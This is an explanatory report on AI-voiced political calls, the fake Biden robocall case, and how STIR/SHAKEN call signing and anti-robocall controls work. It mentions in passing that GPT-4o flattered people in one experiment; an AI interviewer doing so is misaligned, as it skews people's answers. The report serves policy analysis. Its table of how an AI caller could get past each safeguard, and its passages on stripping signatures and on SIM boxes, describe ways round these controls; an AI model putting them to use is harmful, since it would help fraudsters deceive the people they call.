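Civox would not disclose its price but said that Ashley cost much less than paid human callers and more than recorded calls. Its chief executive expected to make tens of thousands of calls a day by the end of 2023 and to reach six figures "pretty soon".

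Daniels came third in the April primary with 8,773 votes, or 14.4%, according to Ballotpedia's *Pennsylvania's 10th Congressional District election, 2024 (April 23 Democratic primary)*. That result doesn't show whether Ashley helped or hurt her campaign, because nobody compared the voters it called with similar voters it did not call. Ashley had completed more than 1,000 calls when Daniels announced it. Even if it had gone on to complete 10,000 and one in twenty had won her a vote, she would have gained only 500 votes, and she finished almost 18,000 behind the winner. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Civox Ashley* now lists the project as "put to rest".

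### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded message that imitated Joe Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", although people who vote in a primary can also vote in November.

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged the calls. On the Saturday morning, he e-mailed a script to a street magician he knew, who used ElevenLabs software to produce the voice and sent back a recording 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. Kramer then gave the recording and a list of likely Democratic voters to Voice Broadcasting, a recorded-message company, which placed 9,581 calls on the Sunday evening.

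Kramer also chose the number voters would see. It belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Kramer told investigators that people in New Hampshire were "more likely to pick up" a call from a local number.

The false number also helped to expose the calls. A confused voter rang the former chair within minutes of the planned start, and by about eight o'clock the former chair had received ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers. The former chair alerted the state attorney general's office the next morning. Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call, but by 31 January the Industry Traceback Group had identified Lingo Telecom as the originating provider of some of the calls. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, whose equipment Voice Broadcasting had used.

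AI supplied only the voice; bulk dialling and faked caller numbers were much older. But voice cloning made the impersonation cheap and quick enough for one person to arrange in a weekend.

No study shows how many people stayed home because of the message. The three voters who later sued Kramer all realised that it was fake and voted anyway, according to the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). People who sue over such a call are probably harder to fool than most.

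### The penalties

Lingo agreed in August 2024 to pay a $1 million civil penalty, half of what the FCC had proposed. The FCC's *Order* (2024) penalised the company for how it had vouched for the calling number, rather than for carrying an AI voice. Lingo had signed 3,978 of the calls with the strongest of three ratings, which is meant for when the provider knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. It had relied on Life's written assurance, its own earlier checks on Life and their 16 years of business together. It admitted that it had done nothing more to check whether Life's own customers had the right to use the number.

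By December 2025, the cases against Kramer had produced an acquittal, an injunction and two orders to pay money, both of which he refused to obey. The larger was a $6 million fine that the FCC issued in September 2024. The commission charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because the offence was serious.

In June 2025 a jury found Kramer not guilty of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had admitted organising the calls, but testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. He also argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was only a straw poll that broke the national party's calendar.

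The voters' civil case required a lower standard of proof than a criminal case, and Kramer never appeared in court to contest it. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of the three voters. The League of Women Voters, which sued alongside them, says the judgment also bars him from making deceptive AI robocalls in any US election. Kramer told reporters he would not pay the $22,500 total, and he has also refused to pay the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

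A Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 made clear that the FCC cannot force anyone to pay a fine, according to *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The Justice Department has to sue and win, and the court can consider the facts afresh. The government can therefore collect the $6 million only if Kramer chooses to pay or it wins such a case.

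### What recorded calls do to turnout

Researchers have run field trials to measure how ordinary recorded calls affect voting. *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* (Shaw, Green and colleagues, 2012) reports one in Texas. Before a 2006 primary, Republican voters received a recorded message from the state's governor endorsing a candidate for the state supreme court. The calls cost about five cents each and had no clear effect on turnout or how people voted. Neither Ashley nor the fake Biden call came with a measurement of its effect on voting.

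In their handbook *Get Out the Vote*, Green and Gerber combine many such trials and estimate that recorded calls have an average effect on turnout close to zero. But in *The Efficacy of Political Advertising*, Kling and Stratmann (2016) tested repeated calls, corrected for differences between people who do and don't pick up, and found that the calls raised turnout.

Both findings could be right if the true effect is small. At five cents a call, one extra vote per 1,000 calls would cost a campaign only $50. But if half of voters normally turn out, a simple trial would need about four million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Researchers can reduce that number by accounting for each person's voting history, but most trials would still miss the effect.

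### Why a conversation might do better

In the trials that Green and Gerber review, calls from people generally raised turnout more than recorded calls did, especially when the callers were unhurried. Like a live caller, an AI agent can say where the polling station is, ask when the person plans to vote and respond to an excuse.

However, some of the effect may depend on the caller being human. A voter may feel more obliged to someone who has given up an evening to make calls. Choi and colleagues found that borrowers broke more of the promises they made to an AI than of those they made to a person, and the same could be true of promises to vote.

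An agent's overall effect also depends on how many people it reaches. Suppose a campaign dials 100,000 numbers, 10% of people answer and half of those stay for a conversation. If each conversation raises the chance of voting by two percentage points, the campaign gains 100 votes, or a tenth of a point across the whole list. An agent could therefore be much more effective than a recording with each person it talks to but have an overall effect too small for most trials to detect.

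A recording can play to voicemail, as Kramer's did, whereas a conversation needs someone to pick up. Phones that screen unknown callers would further reduce the number of conversations.

### The 2026 midterms

AI agents that phone voters to persuade them were still "on the horizon" in April 2026, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, which based this on a conversation with a Republican operative. AI texting spread first. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that a person usually writes the opening message and the AI takes over when someone replies. The texting company Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 by July 2026. Campaigns used AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

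Another supplier, Vector Political, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. At that rate, if a campaign paid three cents a text, it would spend about $3 on each conversation.

AI phone calls might have been cheaper than texting. With Retell's default agent, an answered call costs about 45 cents at the prices used earlier. If only one answered call in five became a real conversation, each conversation would cost at most $2.25. The comparison is rough because it assumes a price for texts and uses list prices for calls, but it suggests that price may not have been the main reason campaigns chose texting.

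The law probably mattered more. Reporters described Ashley as operating in a legal grey area, but in February 2024 the FCC confirmed that its restrictions on artificial voices, which do not apply to text messages, covered AI. Campaigns could still use AI to call the mobile phones of people who had consented, as Elias Law Group advised, but few have that consent for a whole list of voters.

In a petition the FCC received on 31 August 2026, the conservative group Club for Growth asked it to let political callers use artificial voices, including AI, when calling mobile phones without consent. The group's president argued that political speech deserved the same treatment as calls about "package deliveries, bank accounts, and doctor's appointments", according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

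FCC Commissioner Anna Gomez said approving the petition would "bring chaos so close to Election Day". The National Consumer Law Center warned of more unwanted calls and of fakes that mimic recognisable voices (Rouzer, 2026, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*). The FCC invited comments until October, but a spokesperson told Reuters that it had "zero plans" to act on the petition.

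Neither Axios nor Javaid names a campaign that used AI to talk to voters by phone in 2026. That is weak evidence that none did, since suppliers told Javaid their political clients preferred to avoid publicity, partly because they didn't know how voters would react.

AI voices had already reached far more voters in India. Christopher and Bansal (2024), in Wired's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes*, report a large messaging company's estimate of more than 50 million cloned-voice calls in the two months before that year's general election began. Politicians had their own voices cloned to greet voters by name. Unlike the New Hampshire call, these calls used a voice with its owner's permission, though a voter might still believe the politician was calling personally.

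### How people judge AI outreach

In February and March 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested how voters might react to AI campaigning, with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each person named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaigner was a human or an AI chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform people or change their minds.

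The table shows how much each detail changed the average answer on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What people rated | AI instead of a human: US | AI instead of a human: UK | Persuading instead of informing: US | Persuading instead of informing: UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 |
| Threat to their freedom to decide | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
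| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

People objected to AI and to open persuasion for partly different reasons. Open persuasion felt like much more of a threat to their freedom than the use of AI did, but AI lowered their opinion of the organisation behind the campaign more.

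The reaction to persuasion by AI was no worse than the two penalties added together, although the researchers had expected it to be. In Britain, several of the combined penalties were smaller than the sum. British participants who usually avoided political conversations were relatively more willing to talk to an AI than to a human.

AI made no significant difference to whether people said they would take part. A campaign that tracked only replies or completed calls could therefore miss the harm to its reputation and to its chances of reaching the same people again. Other campaigns might suffer too, because people were asked about avoiding future contact from campaigns in general.

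The experiment probably overstates how strongly people would react to a campaign they support, since every participant read about an opposing one. It also measured reactions to a written description rather than a call. Someone who has just had a useful conversation may be more forgiving, as Fish was, and someone interrupted at dinner may be less forgiving.

Political texting shows how quickly a campaign channel can become less effective. Jessica Alter, co-founder of the Democratic technology group Tech for Campaigns, told Javaid that texting worked until campaigns overused it. A woman in Cleveland who received up to five political texts a day said she could not tell who had sent them.

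### AI interviewers in polling

Pollsters have used automated calls for decades, usually with a recorded voice that asks people to press a key for each answer. An AI interviewer can accept answers in ordinary speech, repeat questions and handle interruptions. It can also read every question exactly as written, which human interviewers don't always do.

Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) built an AI phone interviewer for *AI Telephone Surveying* and tested it in two pilot surveys. They measured how many people finished, how many broke off and how satisfied they were. The results suggested that shorter questionnaires and a more responsive agent could improve all three. The participants belonged to the SSRS Opinion Panel, whose members had already agreed to take surveys, so the pilots could not measure how many strangers would stay on the line.

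At the prices used earlier, ten minutes of conversation costs $1.25 with Retell's default agent and $5.80 with an American caller who talks for half of each paid hour. Using the agent for 1,000 interviews of that length would save about $4,550, before the cost of calls that people refuse or abandon. A pollster could spend the savings on more interviews or on calling back people who didn't answer.

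More interviews would not correct for differences in who answers. Suppose voters are evenly split between two candidates, but 2% of the first candidate's supporters complete the survey and 1.6% of the second's do. The poll would show the first candidate ahead 56% to 44%, however many people it reached. Pollsters adjust their results for age, education and other known characteristics, but those adjustments may not account for how people feel about talking to a machine. If distrust of AI is more common among one candidate's supporters, using an AI interviewer could cause the poll to understate that candidate's support.

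The agent's manner could also distort answers. An interviewer that flatters people, as GPT-4o did in the experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, may encourage them to give similar answers to later questions. A pollster would have to restrict the agent to neutral replies and check the recordings. But people may admit an embarrassing or unpopular view more readily to software than to a stranger.

American pollsters, like campaigns, need consent before they call mobile phones with an artificial voice, so they can't have an AI agent ring a random sample of mobile numbers. They can use one to call a panel whose members have agreed in advance to such calls, but they first have to recruit those members by some other method.

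Some campaigns now skip the calls altogether. Axios reports that Republican strategists use Aaru, a company that polls voters simulated by AI. Users say this is much faster and cheaper than traditional polling, but someone still has to ask real voters to check whether the simulated answers are right.

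## How STIR/SHAKEN signs a call and what the signature proves

When Lingo Telecom signed the fake Biden calls, it vouched for a number it had not checked. A STIR/SHAKEN signature is mathematically sound, but it protects only a phone company's statement about its own customer, and that statement may be wrong.

### How the originating provider chooses a level

When the clinic's program places a reminder call, the originating provider chooses one of three attestation levels based on how much it can vouch for. The levels come from a standard by the telecoms industry body ATIS, and the FCC describes the criteria in its May 2026 proposals.

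| Level | What the signing company asserts | How the clinic's call could get it |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call onto the internet-based phone network, knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | The clinic displays a number that the same provider assigned to it |
| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the link to the number | The clinic displays a number it got from a different phone company |
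| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller and only received the call from elsewhere | A call centre abroad rings for the clinic, and the American gateway provider signs the call on arrival |

A B or C attestation means the signing company doesn't know enough to rule out spoofing, but the number shown may still be genuine.

The signing company decides what counts as a legitimate right to a number. The standard leaves this "up to service provider policy", but warns that a lax company may damage its reputation.

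The clinic may also have no direct dealings with the company that signs its calls. Numeracle, a caller-verification company, gave the FCC the example of a firm that makes software for medical offices and adds a feature for automated appointment calls. The firm buys its phone service from someone else and probably doesn't think of itself as a phone company. As a result, the originating provider knows the software firm but perhaps not the clinic. The same could happen when a supplier of AI agents buys phone service in bulk.

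### The token, field by field

The provider next writes the details of the call into a small block of text called a PASSporT, short for Personal Assertion Token. Wendt and Barnes (2019), in *Personal Assertion Token (PaSSporT) Extension for Signature-based Handling of Asserted information*, defined the version that STIR/SHAKEN uses and gave an example with these fields:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
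|---|---|---|
| alg | ES256 | The signing method, a common one based on elliptic curves |
| typ | passport | The type of token |
| ppt | shaken | The version that includes an attestation level |
| x5u | A web address | Where to download the signing company's certificate |
| attest | A | The attestation level |
| dest | 12155550131 | The number called |
| iat | 1443208345 | The time of signing in seconds since the start of 1970, here 25 September 2015 at 19:12:25 UTC |
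| orig | 12155550121 | The caller's number |
| origid | A 36-character code | The provider's own reference for where the call entered its network |

A July 2026 draft revision from the IETF (2026), which writes internet standards, keeps the same nine fields. None of them contains the caller's name, the reason for the call or any audio.

Wendt and Barnes recommend a new origid for every call, so that only the provider can tell which calls came from the same source. This protects customers' privacy but prevents other phone companies from using it to group suspicious calls. The FCC has asked whether providers should be required to put a standard identifier in that field instead.

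### Signed, not encrypted

Every company along a call's route can read a PASSporT, because its fields travel in a standard encoding that needs no key to decode. The FCC misleadingly describes the provider as authenticating a call by "encrypting certain information about the call", which the terminating provider then decrypts. Encryption would hide the fields from anyone without the key.

What the provider adds is a digital signature. It holds a pair of mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that appears in its certificate. If m is the encoded text of the token, the provider calculates:

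**s = Sign(private key, m)**

Anyone who has the public key can then calculate:

**Verify(public key, m, s)**

In practice, verification returns "valid" only if the matching private key produced the signature s and the message m has not changed since.

The provider places the token and its signature in a part of the INVITE called the Identity header, together with the address of its certificate. The header travels with the call set-up message from company to company. The terminating provider then works through these steps:

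1. It downloads the certificate and checks that an approved authority issued it and that it is still valid.
2. It tests the signature with the public key in the certificate.
3. It compares the caller's number, the called number and the time in the token with those in the INVITE.
4. It passes the result and the attestation level to the software that decides whether to connect, label or block the call.

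If a company along the route changes the caller's number in the INVITE, the comparison in step 3 fails. If it also changes the number in the token, the signature check in step 2 fails. A fraudster gains little by copying a token from someone else's call, because each token is tied to one called number and one time.

Removing the token is much easier. The call then arrives unsigned, and the terminating provider can't tell whether it was ever signed.

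The attestation level has a different weakness. Wendt and Barnes point out that the INVITE contains nothing to compare it with. The signature shows that nobody has altered an A attestation since the provider wrote it, but not that the call met the criteria for one.

### Who issues certificates and who can revoke them

A certificate identifies a phone company, not a caller. Three kinds of organisation control who gets one:

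- The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, an industry body, makes the rules for issuing and revoking certificates.
- The company iconectiv, as Policy Administrator, applies those rules and gives each eligible phone company a credential called a service provider code token.
- Certification Authorities, of which there were 11 in April 2026, issue certificates to companies that present this credential.

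To qualify for the credential, a phone company needs an industry company code and a registration form on file with the FCC. Certificates expire, so the company has to keep presenting its credential to get new ones. It may hire another firm to sign its calls, but it has to choose the attestation levels itself and have the calls signed with its own certificate.

The Governance Authority can revoke a company's credential, which prevents the company from renewing its certificates. Companies can appeal to the FCC, though none had by May 2026. The FCC wants quarterly reports on complaints, investigations and revocations, and has asked whether the authority should suspend a company immediately when there is evidence of flagrant abuse.

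### What a valid A does and does not prove

A valid signature proves that a particular phone company's key signed this pair of calling and called numbers at this time. Because only that company should hold the key, it can't easily deny having signed, which helps investigators find the source of a bad call. An A attestation adds the company's claim that it knows who the customer is and that the customer has the right to use the number.

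Suppose a fraudster registers a business, passes a phone company's customer checks and rents a number. An AI agent then calls people from that number and claims to be their bank's fraud department. Because the phone company assigned the number and has identified the customer, the call should get an A under the standard, the same rating as the clinic's call.

The rating doesn't show whether the caller is honest, why they are calling, or whether a person or an AI is speaking. According to the Congressional Research Service, mobile phones often show a "verified" tick or label for A-level calls, which could easily make people think that someone has checked more than the number.

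An A attestation would still be valuable if every phone company awarded it correctly. The fraudster could not display the bank's real number with an A, and would have to persuade people to trust an unfamiliar number.

### How many calls arrive signed

In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share since the company began publishing monthly figures in April 2021. Only 33.8% of calls had an A-level attestation. The signed share was as low as 38.0% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). The table also includes figures from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026) and *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026). The table's last column covers the ten signing companies with the highest robocall shares.

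| Month | Calls that arrived signed | Calls with an A | Share of the ten companies' signed calls with an A |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 38.0% | 25.7% | 89.4% |
| January 2026 | 44.9% | 29.7% | 87.7% |
| July 2026 | 54.3% | 33.7% | 98.6% |
| August 2026 | 54.8% | 33.8% | 71% |

These figures cover calls received by a few hundred phone companies that use TransNexus software, so they may not represent the whole country. The signed share rose by 5.5 percentage points in July alone, but a change in TransNexus's customers, or in how a few large carriers route their calls, could cause such a jump without a general increase in signing.

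The three levels also add up to less than the signed total. In August, A, B and C together made up 47.5% of calls, and another 7.3% were signed but had no reported level. TransNexus doesn't explain the difference. These calls may have had damaged or invalid tokens, or a type of token that has no attestation field, such as the one for forwarded calls. They account for all of August's increase in the signed total, because the sum of the three levels fell by half a point from July.

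The Congressional Research Service (CRS) wrote in May 2026 that about 45% of call traffic was "fully signed", which it defines as having an A attestation. TransNexus's January figures were 44.9% for calls signed at any level and 29.7% for calls signed with an A. The CRS figure is therefore probably the total for all levels, mislabeled, although CRS does not name its source there.

A second figure in the same passage may reflect a similar error. The Congressional Research Service says about 21% of smaller providers' calls are made on internet-based networks. TNS (2025), which analyses calls for phone companies, found that 21% of smaller carriers' calls were signed in the first half of 2025, compared with 84% of calls between seven of the largest providers.

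TNS reported that 85% of calls between the largest carriers were signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% of calls between smaller ones, so a national average describes neither group well. Of the signed calls between the largest carriers, 93% had A-level attestation, or 79% of all calls between them.

### How well an A separates good calls from bad

TransNexus identified 1.6% of A-level calls as robocalls in August, compared with 3.8% of B-level calls and 7.8% of C-level calls. A C-level call was about five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-level call. The level is useful evidence for software that also tracks how fast a number is dialling and how many people have complained about it.

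The lack of an A-level attestation is a poor test for robocalls on its own. Robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls, and about a sixth of those robocalls had an A. If a phone company blocked every call without an A, it would stop two-thirds of its traffic, and about 24 of every 25 blocked calls would not be robocalls. The robocalls it blocked could also include legitimate ones, such as pharmacy reminders.

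The ten companies with the highest robocall shares gave 71% of their signed calls an A, the top rating, in August, down from almost 99% in July. One month's drop is weak evidence of reform because TransNexus ranks companies by the proportion of their signed calls that are robocalls, so a small company can enter or leave the list quickly. Still, in every month shown, the companies on the list gave most of their signed calls an A.

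### How calls lose their signatures

STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use SIP. Many phone companies still connect to each other through TDM, an older type of digital circuit that can't carry the Identity header, which holds the signature. A single TDM link in the middle of a route removes the signature, even if the companies at both ends use modern equipment. If each handover had an 85% chance of using a SIP link, a call with three handovers would keep its signature about 61% of the time.

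A company further along the route can sign the call again, but only with a C, because it has no relationship with the caller.

Some of these losses may be deliberate. ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, and other groups told the FCC that scam callers choose older links to strip out signatures and avoid blocking. TransNexus suspects that some companies sign their calls and then route them over such links, which would let them claim to comply with the rules while hiding their identity from the company that delivers the call. Signed calls between smaller carriers fell by nearly 25% in 2024, according to TNS, which says robocallers exploited those carriers' reliance on older circuits.

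When a call comes from abroad, the American gateway provider usually has no relationship with the caller, so C is the correct attestation level even if the caller is honest. The industry is working on a scheme for authenticating calls across borders, but the FCC has asked whether it would have enough legal power over foreign companies that misused the scheme.

A fraudster overseas can avoid a C attestation by making the call look domestic. A consultant to the American Bankers Association found that illegal callers typically set up phone companies in the United States to start their calls. When someone answers, a second internet call connects them to a scammer overseas. The signature covers only the American part of the connection and may well include an A attestation. This could be one reason so many robocalls appear to begin in the United States.

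A SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards, often dozens or hundreds, does something similar with mobile service. A call arrives at the box over the internet, perhaps from another country, and the box places a new call through one of its cards, as an ordinary mobile phone would. The recipient sees the SIM card's real number, and the mobile company sees a call from one of its own subscribers. The new call may carry a correct A attestation for the card, but the box does not pass on the original caller's details. TNS lists SIM boxes among the methods robocallers use to exploit networks that have not fully moved to internet technology.

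### Careless and false attestations

Numeracle told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls have an A attestation. TransNexus's robocall figures imply only one-sixth, but the two companies count different things. The 48% combines calls that show a false number, which should never have received an A, with calls from numbers that criminals rented properly. The A is correct for the second group, so stricter signing would not remove it.

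The American Bankers Association and its allies analysed 12,900 calls, all of which illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had one of the better ratings, an A or a B. That share overstates the errors, because a B does not certify that the customer has a right to the number.

The clearest evidence comes from calls that display invalid numbers, because no customer can have a right to such a number, so an A attestation is always wrong. In the first half of 2025, TNS found that some of the largest carriers had given an A to about 8% of these calls, while other carriers had given one to 57%.

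The FCC blames much of this on vague rules and missing information. A customer may call through one phone company using a number from another, so the company carrying the call cannot check the number against its own records. Or the customer may buy service from a reseller, sometimes with several companies between that reseller and the one that signs. In both cases the signing company may accept its customer's assurance, as Lingo did.

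Companies can also benefit from choosing the wrong level. David Frankel's ZipDX gave the FCC evidence that some raise the level to make calls look trustworthy, while others lower it to attract less scrutiny. A company that signs its own customers' calls with a C can appear to have only received them from elsewhere.

### What the FCC proposed in May 2026

The commission voted 3–0 for its proposals on 20 May, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The proposals would write the three levels into federal rules and specify what counts as checking a number. A company could award an A if it had itself assigned the number to the customer. It could also rely on a "delegate certificate", an electronic confirmation from the company that assigned the number that someone else may use it. A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers would no longer be enough, and an A would always be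 improper for a number that should never make calls.

The proposals would also forbid companies from deliberately setting an attestation level too high or too low, or from selling higher levels. The basic fine would be $1,000 for each improperly attested call. At that rate, Lingo's 3,978 calls would have cost it almost $4 million, about twice the penalty the FCC originally proposed.

Resellers that serve callers directly would have to choose the level for those calls, because they know the customer best. The originating provider would then sign with that level. The FCC sees a weakness in this plan, since the originating provider might have to sign an A for a caller it knew nothing about. A dishonest reseller could give all its customers an A until someone caught it.

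Several other measures would reduce the number of unsigned calls:

- Phone companies could not deliberately send a call over an older link when they were able to use one that preserves the signature.
- Intermediate and terminating providers would have to block internet calls that showed an American number and reached them unsigned, except for emergency and other public safety calls. Gateway providers could still accept unsigned calls from abroad.
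- Every intermediate provider that received a call over an older link and passed it on over the internet would have to sign it. At present, only the first one in the route must do so.
- Companies could no longer claim an exemption on the grounds that they cannot get the credential needed for signing. FCC staff reviewed 338 filings that made this claim and found that none explained it adequately.

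The FCC acknowledges that the blocking rule could backfire. A company that wanted to hide its calls might give up its internet connections so that an older link really was its only option. The rule would work better if the older links disappeared, but replacing them is expensive for small carriers.

Stricter signing could also harm honest callers who do not fit the categories. Convo runs a video relay service, in which an interpreter places calls for deaf people who use sign language. Convo told the FCC that its phone company planned to give these calls a C, and it feared that other companies would block them or mark them as spam. The FCC has asked whether such calls should automatically get an A, and whether criminals would exploit that exception.

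The commission also asked whether, once the ratings are reliable, it should bar phone companies from blocking A-level calls or labeling them as spam. That would help honest businesses whose calls are wrongly labeled as spam, but it would also protect a fraudster with a properly rented number.

### The proposal for verified names

An earlier FCC proposal, from October 2025, would require a terminating provider that signals A-level attestation to someone's phone to also send the caller's verified name or other verified identity information (Federal Register, 2025). Mondaq's *FCC Announces Comment Dates for Its Caller Identity Verification Notice* says the originating provider would have to verify that information before giving a call that attestation. The information would travel as Rich Call Data, an extension that adds details such as a name or logo to the signed data. The FCC also proposed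 a marker for calls from abroad.

Showing the caller's name would help because few people know their bank's phone numbers by heart. If a caller claimed to be from the bank but the screen showed an unfamiliar company, the person answering would have a reason to hang up. The protection would depend largely on how carefully providers checked names, since a fraudster could register a real company with an official-sounding name.

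The duty would also apply only when the terminating provider chose to signal an A-level attestation, so a provider could avoid the expense by showing no tick.

TNS argued that the FCC should fix improper ratings before using an A rating to trigger the display of the caller's name. Otherwise, a caller who wrongly obtained an A might appear under a false name that looked verified. The May proposals partly address that objection, so it would make sense to enforce them first.

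Neither set of proposals appears to have become binding by early December 2026. Comments on the naming plan closed in January, with replies due by 3 February. A July notice from the FCC (2026) still described the May definitions as proposed. The rules the commission adopted in November cover which internet phone companies may get numbers directly, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. They do not change how companies sign calls.

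### Figures that would show the repair working

In 2025 the FCC asked how it should judge STIR/SHAKEN, and whether to count the spoofed or illegal calls it prevents, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025). Prevented calls are hard to count because nobody knows how many such calls criminals would have made without the system. The Congressional Research Service says that some credit STIR/SHAKEN with an 11% fall in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022, but that its effect on total robocalls is hard to isolate.

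The signed share is easier to measure, but there is no agreed target. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus considered 43.5% too low for authentication to be effective, and the following August it still thought 54.8% was far from enough. Short-term changes can also mislead. The share of calls with an A attestation fell from 29.7% in January to 27.6% in April (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026*, 2026), then rose to 33.8% by August. A lasting fix should show up mainly in calls between smaller carriers, only 17.5% of which arrived signed in 2025.

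A better measure of honest signing would be the share of calls from invalid numbers that receive an A attestation. That share should fall from 8% and 57% to almost nothing, and the FCC could ask every large terminating provider to report it each month. The bankers could also repeat their study of spoofed numbers, with separate totals for A and B. ZipDX found that the originating provider had signed about 65% of the calls that investigators traced to their source. That figure should approach 100% if companies stop sending unsigned calls and signatures are not lost in transit.

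By contrast, the share of illegal calls with an A could rise even as the system improved. Of 100 illegal calls, for example, 40 might come from properly rented numbers and have an A. If the other 60 showed false numbers and 20 of those wrongly had an A, the share with an A would be 60%. If phone companies then stopped giving A's to false numbers and blocked 40 of the 60 calls showing them, only 60 illegal calls would get through. The 40 from rented numbers would still have an A, so the share would rise to 67%. Regulators therefore need to count the calls and record whether each number was false or rented.

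Those counts would also show whether criminals had switched methods. If spoofed calls fell by half and illegal calls from rented numbers rose by the same number of calls, the signatures would be working, but people would receive just as many illegal calls. Any reduction in that total would have to come from the companies that decide who can rent a number.

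## Vetting, blocking, tracing and punishing callers

A fraudster who rents a genuine number can get a correct A attestation, so stopping the calls depends on the companies that sell the service, carry the traffic and keep the records. American phone companies have six main tools for this.

| Tool | What the phone company looks at | When it acts | How an AI caller could get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
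| Customer vetting ("know your customer", or KYC) | Who the customer is and what calls they plan to make | Before the first call, and again if something looks wrong | Apply through a front company |
| Vetting of upstream providers (KYUP) | The owners and record of a company that hands over calls | Before signing a contract, and while calls are flowing | Use a company that mixes its calls with honest ones |
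| Robocall Mitigation Database | Whether the company handing over calls is on the FCC's register | Whenever it accepts calls from another company | Use a company that has re-registered under a new name |
| Do-not-originate list | The number on display | As the call is set up | Rent a genuine number |
| Blocking or labelling by pattern | How many calls a number makes, how many connect and where they start | Once a pattern has built up | Make a few calls from each of many numbers |
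| Traceback | The route of one suspicious call | Hours or days after the call | Avoid people who would report it |

The simplest blocking tools are do-not-originate lists, which contain numbers that should never make a call, such as a bank's incoming-only line, unassigned numbers, and numbers that investigators have linked to fraud. The Congressional Research Service says phone companies have had to block calls from such numbers since 15 December 2025. There is no official list, so each company compiles or buys its own. A match is strong evidence of fraud, whereas a suspicious calling pattern usually leads only to a spam label or a closer look.

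### Following one call back to its source

The Industry Traceback Group, which the trade association USTelecom set up in 2015, traces calls on the FCC's behalf. Suppose a call that displays a bank's number reaches a "honeypot", a phone line that investigators keep to attract suspicious calls. The trace then runs as follows:

1. The group enters the details of the call in an online portal and asks the company that delivered it where it came from.
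2. The group works back along the route, one company at a time, until it reaches the originating provider or a dead end.
3. The originating provider investigates its customer. If the customer broke the law, the provider has to stop the calls, which can mean closing the account.

Bercu (2025), who runs the group, testified to a House committee that a call's route sometimes includes half a dozen companies or more. Each has 24 hours to respond, so tracing a call through six companies could take six days, long enough for a fraudster to move to another account. Some companies already respond automatically. The FCC has asked whether to require this of all companies, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

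A completed trace identifies an account, which may belong to a front company or to a reseller that knows little about its own customers. If the trace leads abroad, the last American company it reaches can name the foreign company that sent it the call, but the foreign company may not respond to inquiries.

Tracing can still protect people if it is quick. Bercu (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee about a pilot in which several large banks and carriers identify calls that spoof a bank's number, trace them and look for other people the caller may have targeted. If a bank learned who those people were the same day, it could hold their transfers. Bercu called the early results promising but gave no figures for them.

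### When calls are few, long and varied

Callers had learned to spread their calls over many numbers before AI agents arrived. According to Telecompetitor, YouMail found that campaigns offering pre-approved loans made hundreds of millions of calls a month from thousands of numbers, often with only a few calls from each. Blocking one of those numbers stops very few calls. The FCC said in December 2025 that robocallers obtain large quantities of numbers to get around defences.

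Spreading calls across many numbers is cheap. A campaign that makes 100,000 calls a day from ten numbers makes 10,000 from each, which no ordinary phone does. If it uses 5,000 numbers, each makes 20 calls a day, about as many as a busy office worker. At $2 a month per number, the 5,000 numbers cost $10,000 a month, or less than half a cent per call over 22 working days.

AI agents also remove other clues. Calls that play a recording tend to be short and identical, so software can match the audio of one to another. An agent's calls vary in length and wording, and the successful ones last as long as a normal conversation.

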